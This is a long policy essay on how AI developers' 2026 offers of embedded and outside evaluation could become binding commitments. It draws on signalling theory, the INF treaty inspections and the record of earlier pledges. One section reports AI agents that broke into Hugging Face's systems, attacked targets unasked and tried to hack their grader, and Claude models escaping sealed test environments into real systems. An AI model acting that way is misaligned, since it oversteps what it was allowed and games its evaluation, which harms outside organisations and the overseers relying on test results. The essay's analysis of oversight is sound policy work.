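# Turning AI developers' offers of outside evaluation into binding commitments before the terms are settled

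## What the developers have offered, and what they left open

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies do much of the safety testing of their own models and write the published accounts of it. Outsiders have mostly had a smaller role, in which a research group gets a model some time before its release, tests it and reports how it performed.

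In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to go further and let outsiders work inside their companies. At the end of that month six US firms signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump, promising external checks. None of the three texts settles who the outsiders will be, what they may see, who will pay them or what they may publish.

### Basic terms

If a developer announces only that outsiders may check it, anyone who wants to rely on that offer still needs to know which outsiders may do so, who picks them, and who pays for their time. They also need to know whether the evaluators will test the model or investigate the company's conduct, and whether they will see internal records or only the product that customers use. If the evaluators find something bad, it must be clear whether they may publish it and whether the developer may remove passages first. It must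 also be clear whether the developer can dismiss them after a month, and what consequences it would face for doing so.

The answers to these questions are the *terms* of the offer: its provisions on scope, access, choice of evaluator, payment, publication, duration and remedies. A *pledge* is a public statement of what a developer will do, with no agreed means of enforcement. A *binding commitment* is one where someone can establish a breach and someone has the power to sanction it. A contract for "meaningful access" commits a developer to little, even with heavy damages attached, because nobody could show that the access was not meaningful. A promise of six desks until next June is easy to check, but it remains a pledge if nobody can do anything when the developer removes them early. Calling something a pledge implies nothing about the developer's sincerity, and developers may keep pledges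 for years.

The word "check" also covers two different jobs. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well a safeguard works. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it tries to without being asked. An *audit* checks a developer's conduct or claims against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests that its own policy requires. Because an audit needs a standard, it matters who wrote that standard.

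An *outside evaluator* is a person or body that does either job and is not part of the developer. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer for a period, with access to staff and internal systems.

### Anthropic's pledge of 12 September

The first offer came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that developers should slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that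 Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for it. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own and at once.

Under that step, a company gives "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, as an example of who might do this. The team would audit whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, help evaluate the alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend), and report incidents.

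All of this extends to training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. This widens the scope of evaluation, because an outsider who receives a model shortly before release sees it only after the company has trained it and possibly begun using it internally.

Further on, Amodei offers the evaluators desks, badges and access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. *Employee-level access* here means access comparable to those teams'. This is narrower and more useful than "employee-like" alone, since a salesperson and an engineer working on the next model see very different things. The evaluators should also have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation from October.

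Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, but Amodei wants outside evaluators because, he admits, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also argues that companies should set voluntary standards alongside legislation rather than wait for Congress, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly.

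He also cites the precedent of banking regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. The comparison explains the working arrangement well but not the authority behind it. Bank supervisors answer to a public body with legal powers, and the bank cannot send them away because they are not there at its invitation. Amodei does call on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's step, and he raised legislation again in November.

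The phrase "employee-like" raises another difficulty. Employees see a lot partly because they owe their employer confidentiality, and they normally need permission to publish an awkward finding. Amodei promised both an insider's access and an outsider's freedom to publish, but left open how to reconcile them. According to The Indian Express, both companies were worried by October that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

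### OpenAI's matching pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day in four sentences. He called "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea, wrote "we will do the same", and said OpenAI would have more to share soon (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

It is unclear what "the same" covers. On a generous reading, Altman committed to all of Amodei's first step, including the training pipelines, the incident reports and the freedom to publish. But his own sentence mentions only independent evaluators and employee-like access, without the word "embedded", and a narrow reading would hold him to just that. Nobody had to settle this in September, but it became a dispute once there were contracts to compare with the post. When OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, the blogger thezvi welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good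 Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of what Altman had pledged.

A longer statement from Altman followed within days. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving the public some assurance, and that it was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". That wording commits OpenAI to less than "we will do the same". More substantively, Altman argued that the industry's older safety policies concentrated on the release of finished models and that attention now has to move to development. He disclosed that OpenAI writes explicit "safety cases", reasoned arguments that an activity is acceptably safe, before large training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities. An outside evaluator could test these safety cases.

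OpenAI also set out a position on testing procedure that month. According to The Indian Express, it said developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said evaluators should control their findings and have "editorial independence", while developers may protect sensitive information. This position is more detailed than the post on X, but it may give evaluators less access. Staff doing risk assessment have standing access and can pursue new questions as they arise, while an evaluator who must settle scope and access in advance can look only where the agreement allows.

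Two other heads of AI companies expressed support without offering anything. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

### The White House Accord of 29 September

The third text has more signatories and less detail on outside evaluation. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Trump signed the one-page accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that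 Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

Long extracts of the wording appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
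2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators and sees to it that the company remedies what they find.

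The third layer is the one that concerns outsiders, and its wording leaves two decisions to each company. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets the company choose between two different jobs, and "as intended" measures a control against the company's own intentions. If a developer designs its monitoring to look at one conversation in a thousand, and it does so, the control is operating as intended. An outside evaluator could truthfully confirm this without telling the public whether one in a thousand is enough. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", which might eventually fill this gap. For now, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

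The accord also goes further than the pledges. It assigns the duty to fix problems first to the internal team and then to the board committee, and it extends the promise of outside checks to Google, Meta and xAI, whose leaders had not offered them in the exchange of 12 September.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but Hindustan Times reported that it is not legally enforceable. In the accord's closing sentences, the signatories write that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and the companies say they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. The accord sets no date for legislation and no condition that would trigger it. A legislator could still quote it to the six firms as their written agreement that such rules might be reasonable.

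*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the September accord with Trump's order of the previous June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The firm reads the accord as a shift towards corporate self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That message is quite different from Amodei's call to slow down, though he signed both the call and the accord.

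### The three texts compared

| Term | Amodei's essay (Anthropic) | Altman's post (OpenAI) | White House Accord (six firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety practices and commitments; incidents; alignment of models and of training | Only "the same" | Whether the company's own controls work "as intended" |
| Access | Comparable to internal risk teams; details open | "Employee-like" | Nothing |
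| Choice of evaluator | METR as an example | "Independent"; no names | "Independent external"; no common auditor |
| Payment | Open | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publication | Key findings "without editorial control"; details open | Nothing; "editorial independence" added later | Reports to a board committee; nothing on the public |
| Duration | "Ongoing" and "permanent"; no fixed term | Nothing | Nothing |
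| Sanction for breach | None | None | None; may become law |

Payment is unsettled in all of the developers' offers. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding did not yet exist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It had already named Accenture, a consultancy and business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work directly.

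Amodei's text has the most content, and it is the only one of the three that an outsider could compare with a later contract in any detail. It still leaves much to negotiation. For instance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the terms that METR obtained at Anthropic in October exclude customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, as a rule, model architecture. A reader of the September essay could have guessed some of these exceptions but could not have known exactly what Anthropic would exclude. As the bottom row of the table shows, all three texts are pledges in the sense defined above, including the accord, even though it was signed.

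### Why the offers came in September

The most direct cause was a series of accidents during testing. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments that should have been sealed and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Someone who evaluates only a finished model would have had little chance of seeing these incidents, because they happened during the developers' own testing, and that is a fair argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

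The Hugging Face attack led Amodei to worry that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says he changed his mind because of this worry and because AI had, since roughly the summer, begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Both reasons are his judgements about where AI is heading, not findings of the incident reports.

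Staff also put pressure on the developers. In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. Resignations followed, and Alberto singles out that of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. In Alberto's view, Coxon's departure brought safety concerns into the mainstream just before the essay appeared. Safety researchers had also left OpenAI, and those who quit accused the industry of racing towards superintelligence without sufficient controls, according to a Portuguese-language news report, *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026).

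The companies also had investors to think about. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft registration statement with US securities regulators, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. On the day he matched Amodei's pledge, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 and said the company had too much to do, including safety work. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was by then ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. He asks whether an industry in that position should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

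## Tactic or concession: how to read a stated willingness to be checked

Amodei may have offered outsiders desks and badges because he wants them to find Anthropic's mistakes. He may also have expected the offer to calm legislators and investors without requiring Anthropic to give up much. Outsiders can't observe his motives, and he could have written much the same essay in either case. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly by asking what a party gives up by making an offer.

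### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap talk* is a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in 1982. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends such a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message can be informative if the two want similar things, but it gets vaguer as their interests diverge. In their best-known example, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to pick that number, and the sender wants the receiver to pick one that is higher by a fixed amount. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the receiver's pick and the number that side wants. If the fixed amount is a quarter or more, the receiver can learn nothing from any message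 and should ignore it.

A pledge of openness is close to that extreme. A *tactical* developer wants the benefits of looking open but would avoid the checks if it could. It wants the public's trust as much as a sincere developer does, and since making the pledge requires nothing of either, both will make it.

A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers can observe education but not ability. Studying takes more effort for less able people. If the extra pay is worth that effort only for able workers, only they will study, and employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

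The same condition applies to developers. Let *B* be what a developer gains when the public believes it is sincere, and let *C* be the cost of making the offer. The offer separates sincere developers from tactical ones when

*C* (sincere) < *B* < *C* (tactical).

If both types of developer gain more than they lose by making the offer, both will make it and nobody learns anything from it. To tell them apart, the tactical developer has to lose more by the act than the other type does. A billion-dollar donation doesn't separate them, because it costs both a billion dollars. Giving up editorial control (the power to approve or change an evaluator's conclusions) does better, because a developer that plans to hide bad findings has more to lose when someone else can publish them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for a related property, which is how hard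 it is to send a signal successfully without performing the act that goes with it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can *sink costs* by taking a loss up front, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer a loss only if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat and voters would punish a retreat.

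For outside evaluation, the distinction matters most after the offer. Money that a developer has already spent does not change what it will want to do next year, so sunk costs are mainly evidence about its motive. A penalty for breach ties the developer's hands by changing what it will want to do, which can work even if it never meant its promise.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They describe four mechanisms, and the last column below shows how each applies to outside evaluation.

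| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in *Decoding Intentions* | Possible example in outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it backs down | Public commitments to test models | A contract with a penalty for ending access early |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Delaying a training run so that evaluators can finish |
| Installment costs | Over time | Sustained verification of AI systems | Staff time for evaluators, every month |
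| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later | Investment in more interpretable models | Secure systems for evaluators that the developer's own staff can also use |

The brief defines a costly signal more broadly than Spence does. It includes any statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary harm if it fails to follow through, so a public promise can qualify. But a promise works as a signal only if an audience can tell that the sender has backed down. Altman's "we will do the same" binds OpenAI loosely, because readers can disagree about what "the same" included. Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control binds Anthropic more tightly, because a contract that gave the company a veto would plainly contradict it.

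### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 developers are sincere and 100 are tactical, so an observer who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 50% chance of being sincere. Of these, 95 sincere developers and 90 tactical ones make a vague pledge to welcome outside evaluators. Since 95 of the 185 that made the pledge are sincere, learning that a developer made it raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

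Suppose that 70% of the sincere developers in this group also sign away editorial control, and 10% of the tactical ones do. That makes 66.5 sincere signers and 9 tactical ones, so the probability that a signer is sincere rises to 88%. For a developer that made the pledge but refused to sign, the probability falls to 26%. It stays above zero because some sincere developers have other reasons to refuse, such as a fear of leaking dangerous details.

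The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of tactical developers would sign. If half would, the 88% drops to 60%. They might well sign if they expected to pick a friendly evaluator, or to use a redaction right (the narrower power to remove confidential or dangerous details) to remove whatever embarrassed them. The same clause can therefore be a stronger signal in some contracts than in others.

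### The case that the offers were tactical

The tactical reading assumes that developers had reason to fear stricter laws, which is fairly secure. A federal bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, dated from the summer, and political momentum had since moved towards safety, according to comments that thezvi collects in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

It also assumes that voluntary restraint can forestall law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in a 2000 paper on corporate environmentalism. In their model, citizens who want regulation must pay to organise and lobby for it. If firms clean up enough on their own, the remaining gain from a law is too small to justify that expense, so citizens don't lobby. The paper also found that US firms cut toxic releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation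 groups, was greater. But the firms in the model do clean up, and under some conditions everyone ends up better off. A developer that wants to forestall a law may therefore have to offer real checks, at least while the threat lasts. In return, it gets a lighter regime than the law would have imposed.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay. Aditya Sinha, a policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, put the expected value of the listing above $2 trillion. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) places Amodei at the Nasdaq on 19 November, ahead of the listing. By 1 December the company had gone public at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan blog post that takes the most cynical view of his proposals.

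The timing is weaker evidence of a tactic than it looks. A tactical company would want to reassure investors before a listing, and a sincere one would want to speak soon after its models had broken into other people's systems. Both events fell in the same months, so in the terms of the worked example, the timing is about as likely under either hypothesis and barely changes the estimate. A coming listing is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's pledge, since Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 on the day he made the pledge. Alberto mentions the reading of the essay as a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" and replies that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

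Another tactical reading is that the leading developers want regulation, provided that it suits them. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Sinha answers with the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry acquires regulation and runs it for its own benefit. Rules that require a certificate for each level of capability could preserve the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Hot Air adds that the evaluators would come from a network of institutions tied to Anthropic's founders and investors. But Sinha sees a weakness in this explanation, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them.

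Avoiding law and shaping it are different aims, and evidence for one can count against the other. Amodei's call for governments to impose embedded evaluators on his competitors is some evidence against the view that he wants to prevent legislation, but it fits the capture theory well. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated, which would have displaced some state laws, fits a mixture of the two aims.

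Sinha's argument is stronger when applied to the other chief executives. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but none named a rate at which progress should slow, and Sinha concludes that the endorsements "cost nothing". Musk's "Dario is right" is about as clear an example as the episode contains of an endorsement that commits the speaker to nothing. Sinha also reports that Musk was one of three executives whose phone calls to Trump in August had stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry.

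### What Anthropic says it has paid

The fullest argument about Anthropic's sincerity was a public exchange between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Amodei. Calvin had criticised the company's response to the leak of its draft bill and listed nine things he found hard to reconcile with its stated mission. Amodei answered at length, and thezvi reproduces much of the exchange.

The first four items on Calvin's list concern speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing capacity, Claude's leading role in 26% of the company's AI development work, and heavy spending on accelerating research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. They do little to separate the two hypotheses, because a company would buy chips whether it believed in Anthropic's declared strategy or only wanted to win. That strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic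 raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible, and Amodei argues that this works far better from the frontier.

Calvin made two other criticisms that are more telling. He objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and that it had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He may be right as a matter of management, but a company has to give up flexibility to bind itself.

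The remaining three were an early letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, a remark after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled these better.

He then gave his own list of acts from the past year that he says were good for safety and bad for business:

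- Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate requests, enough that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude.
- It had its Mythos class of models in February but held back general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this gave up much of a lead of several months.
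- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries, and lobbies for export controls that its industry partners dislike.
- In June he called publicly for government power to block the release of models.

He also pointed to "the events of February 2026", meaning the company's clash with the Pentagon. thezvi's summary also lists the long safety reports and a recent contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

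thezvi accepts that these acts came at substantial cost, and does not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", but believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. Amodei himself acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. The Mythos delay, for example, also protected the company from blame for whatever customers might have done with the model. The biology filters are harder to explain away. They are an installment cost that Anthropic pays every day in lost customers, and a tactical company could have loosened them quietly.

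The list makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's concern about safety is only a pose, but it is weaker evidence that the company would accept outside evaluation. Most of the acts are restraints that the company chose, designed and can reverse, and it writes the safety reports on its models itself. A developer can care a great deal about safety and still prefer to judge itself. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and for a government power to block releases comes closest to accepting someone else's judgement. Calvin's complaint about the draft bill was that it would have weakened state law.

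On 30 November Amodei claimed that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reported. If so, the company has already given up time that matters when competing with other developers. Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary scheduling problem, but an embedded evaluator with access to the training plans could.

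### Inspections in the 1987 missile treaty

Arms control has a well-documented case of a party that said it was willing to be checked and then had to decide whether to follow through. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had proposed on-site inspections in arms treaties for more than 30 years, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the US inspection agency. Inspection rights were reciprocal, so whenever the United States demanded inspections, it was also offering to accept them.

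In March 1987 US negotiators proposed the right to visit suspect sites at short notice. An official told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, that neither side could refuse such a demand and that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. Few US officials expected Moscow to accept the whole package. A participant's memoir in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) goes further, claiming that substantial elements of the Reagan administration did not want any agreement that could be obtained, and so argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections that were "deliberately unrealistic".

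Moscow then surprised the Americans by accepting the principle, and it offered to go further than they would, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records. In July the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide. The earlier plan had let each side keep 100 warheads. In late August the United States scaled back its inspection proposal.

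Time reported then that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original plan because "they feared the Soviets might agree". A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". The chief US negotiator, Maynard Glitman, recalls in an oral history published by ADST that a colleague called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because the Soviets could have demanded entry to a breakfast cereal factory.

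The administration denied that it had retreated. Its spokespeople argued in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that a total ban is easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads, because under a ban any missile is a violation. This is a good argument, and Washington had made it before it needed to justify trimming its plan.

The government's own classified history of the talks, which the CIA has since released, confirms the retreat and gives both reasons. After Moscow accepted the worldwide ban, the United States re-examined its demand for suspect-site inspections. It weighed their benefits against Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in America, and settled for inspections "short of 'anywhere, anytime'". According to the same history, the Soviet draft treaty of April had left out suspect-site inspections, and in June the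 two sides still "differed radically" over them. The popular version, in which Moscow simply said yes, leaves this out. Glitman thought some of the Soviet offers were propaganda Moscow was not prepared to carry out.

So both readings partly pass this test. Some American officials had supported a demand that they expected Moscow to refuse, and their reciprocal offer meant little to them until it looked as if Moscow might accept. Others had a sound technical reason to ask for less. An observer in August 1987 could not have told the two groups apart from the revised proposal, because both wanted the same revision. A developer that offers "employee-like access" and then narrows it during negotiations puts outsiders in a similar position. They would learn more from the reasons it gives for each exclusion, and from whether those reasons existed before anyone accepted the offer, than from the narrowed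 offer itself.

The inspection rights that survived the retreat still went far beyond those in earlier agreements. In 1987 the United States carried out a single on-site inspection under an existing European agreement on military exercises. Under the INF Treaty, by Harahan's count, US inspectors could visit 130 Soviet sites and Soviet inspectors 31 American ones, and the two countries together had the right to more than 340 inspections in the first year. Washington even recovered one of the measures it had dropped in August. In October the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20, a banned missile, looked much like that of a permitted one, and then proposed that American inspectors continuously monitor the gates of the plant at Votkinsk.

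### How much motive matters once terms bind

The treaty also suggests that sincerity may matter less than it seems at the time. Just before the signing, Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. The National Security Archive judges that he got Gorbachev "almost completely wrong". But the treaty did not depend on reading Gorbachev correctly, because it specified which sites inspectors could enter and how many could stay. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles between them.

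The details mattered when the host was reluctant. Soviet officials at first told American inspectors that the SS-20 was too unstable to come out of its canister, but the inspectors got their measurements, as one of their officials recounts in a volume from the National Academies Press. The equivalent for a developer would be a contract that names the systems evaluators may see and provides a remedy if the developer refuses access. A developer whose offer was only a tactic would, once it signed, have to open the same systems as a sincere one or face that remedy.

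The objection is that no contract covers everything. US inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty. The deputy director of central intelligence told senators that these inspections could not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere in the Soviet Union (CIA, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). A Los Angeles Times opinion piece of the time, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, called inspection "oversold" and warned that it could prove to be the treaty's major weakness.

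This objection is stronger for AI than it was for missiles. An SS-20 stayed the same object for the life of the treaty, whereas a developer may later adopt a training method that nobody thought to put in the contract, and its managers would then decide whether to tell the evaluators. Its staff also decide every day how frankly to answer questions they could lawfully deflect. Binding terms can reduce this discretion by requiring the developer to disclose new systems as it builds them, but someone inside the company still has to judge what counts as new.

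Motive also affects how long the terms last. The INF Treaty remained in force when the Soviet Union dissolved, but it ended in August 2019 after the United States announced its withdrawal.

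## What became of earlier pledges

AI developers have been making public promises about safety since 2023, and many of those promises have come due. The companies kept some, rewrote others and let a few lapse without comment. This record gives a rough idea of how far to rely on a developer's promise when nobody can enforce it, though it doesn't show what Anthropic or OpenAI intended in September 2026.

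### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have both outsiders and their own staff attack their models to find flaws (*red-teaming*), share information about risks with governments, and protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

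In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

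The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple scored 13%. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Security for model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing on it. (Another passage in the paper has 22.9%, which does not fit the scores of the individual companies.)

These figures measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept most of the others without saying so. It might have had good reason to keep quiet about weight security, since a detailed description of its defences would help an attacker. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta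 earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. If so, a high score may partly reflect a company's promise to do what it would have done anyway.

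One indicator, whether a company shares non-public information with the government, bears directly on outside evaluation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because each had signed an agreement letting the US AI Safety Institute test its models. The other 14 companies had also promised the White House that they would share such information, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that they had done so.

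### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks from its models. Four more companies joined later. Under the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company could change its approach afterwards but had to publicly explain why.

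By August 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among the other eight. So 40% of the signatories failed to keep a promise that had a fixed date, was made to the British and South Korean governments, and required little more than a document.

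The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was harsher than METR. In February 2025 it found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to deliver every component of what they had promised, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The two findings are compatible, because METR made its count six months later and included any company that had published a policy.

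In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the content of the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A low score means that a company promised little, at least by the standards of industries with decades of practice, not that it broke its word. The researchers rated only the written text, so a company's internal practice may be better or worse.

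The most useful finding is that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show later that they failed to act. Firmer wording was available, since a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54%.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company that promises annual external audits of its compliance, scored highest on outside audits and reviews. Anthropic came next. It promises roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it has followed its own procedures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. Companies outside the leading group sometimes promise more, and Stelling and colleagues suggest one reason may be that they face less pressure to keep their promises.

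Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had dropped a promise of outside evaluation. In February 2025 the company committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the version it published that August, it says only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed "would" to "may" elsewhere in the document. The researchers found no clear justification for the changes, though xAI had promised in Seoul to explain revisions of this kind. They caution that its internal practice may have stayed the same.

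### Early access for government testers

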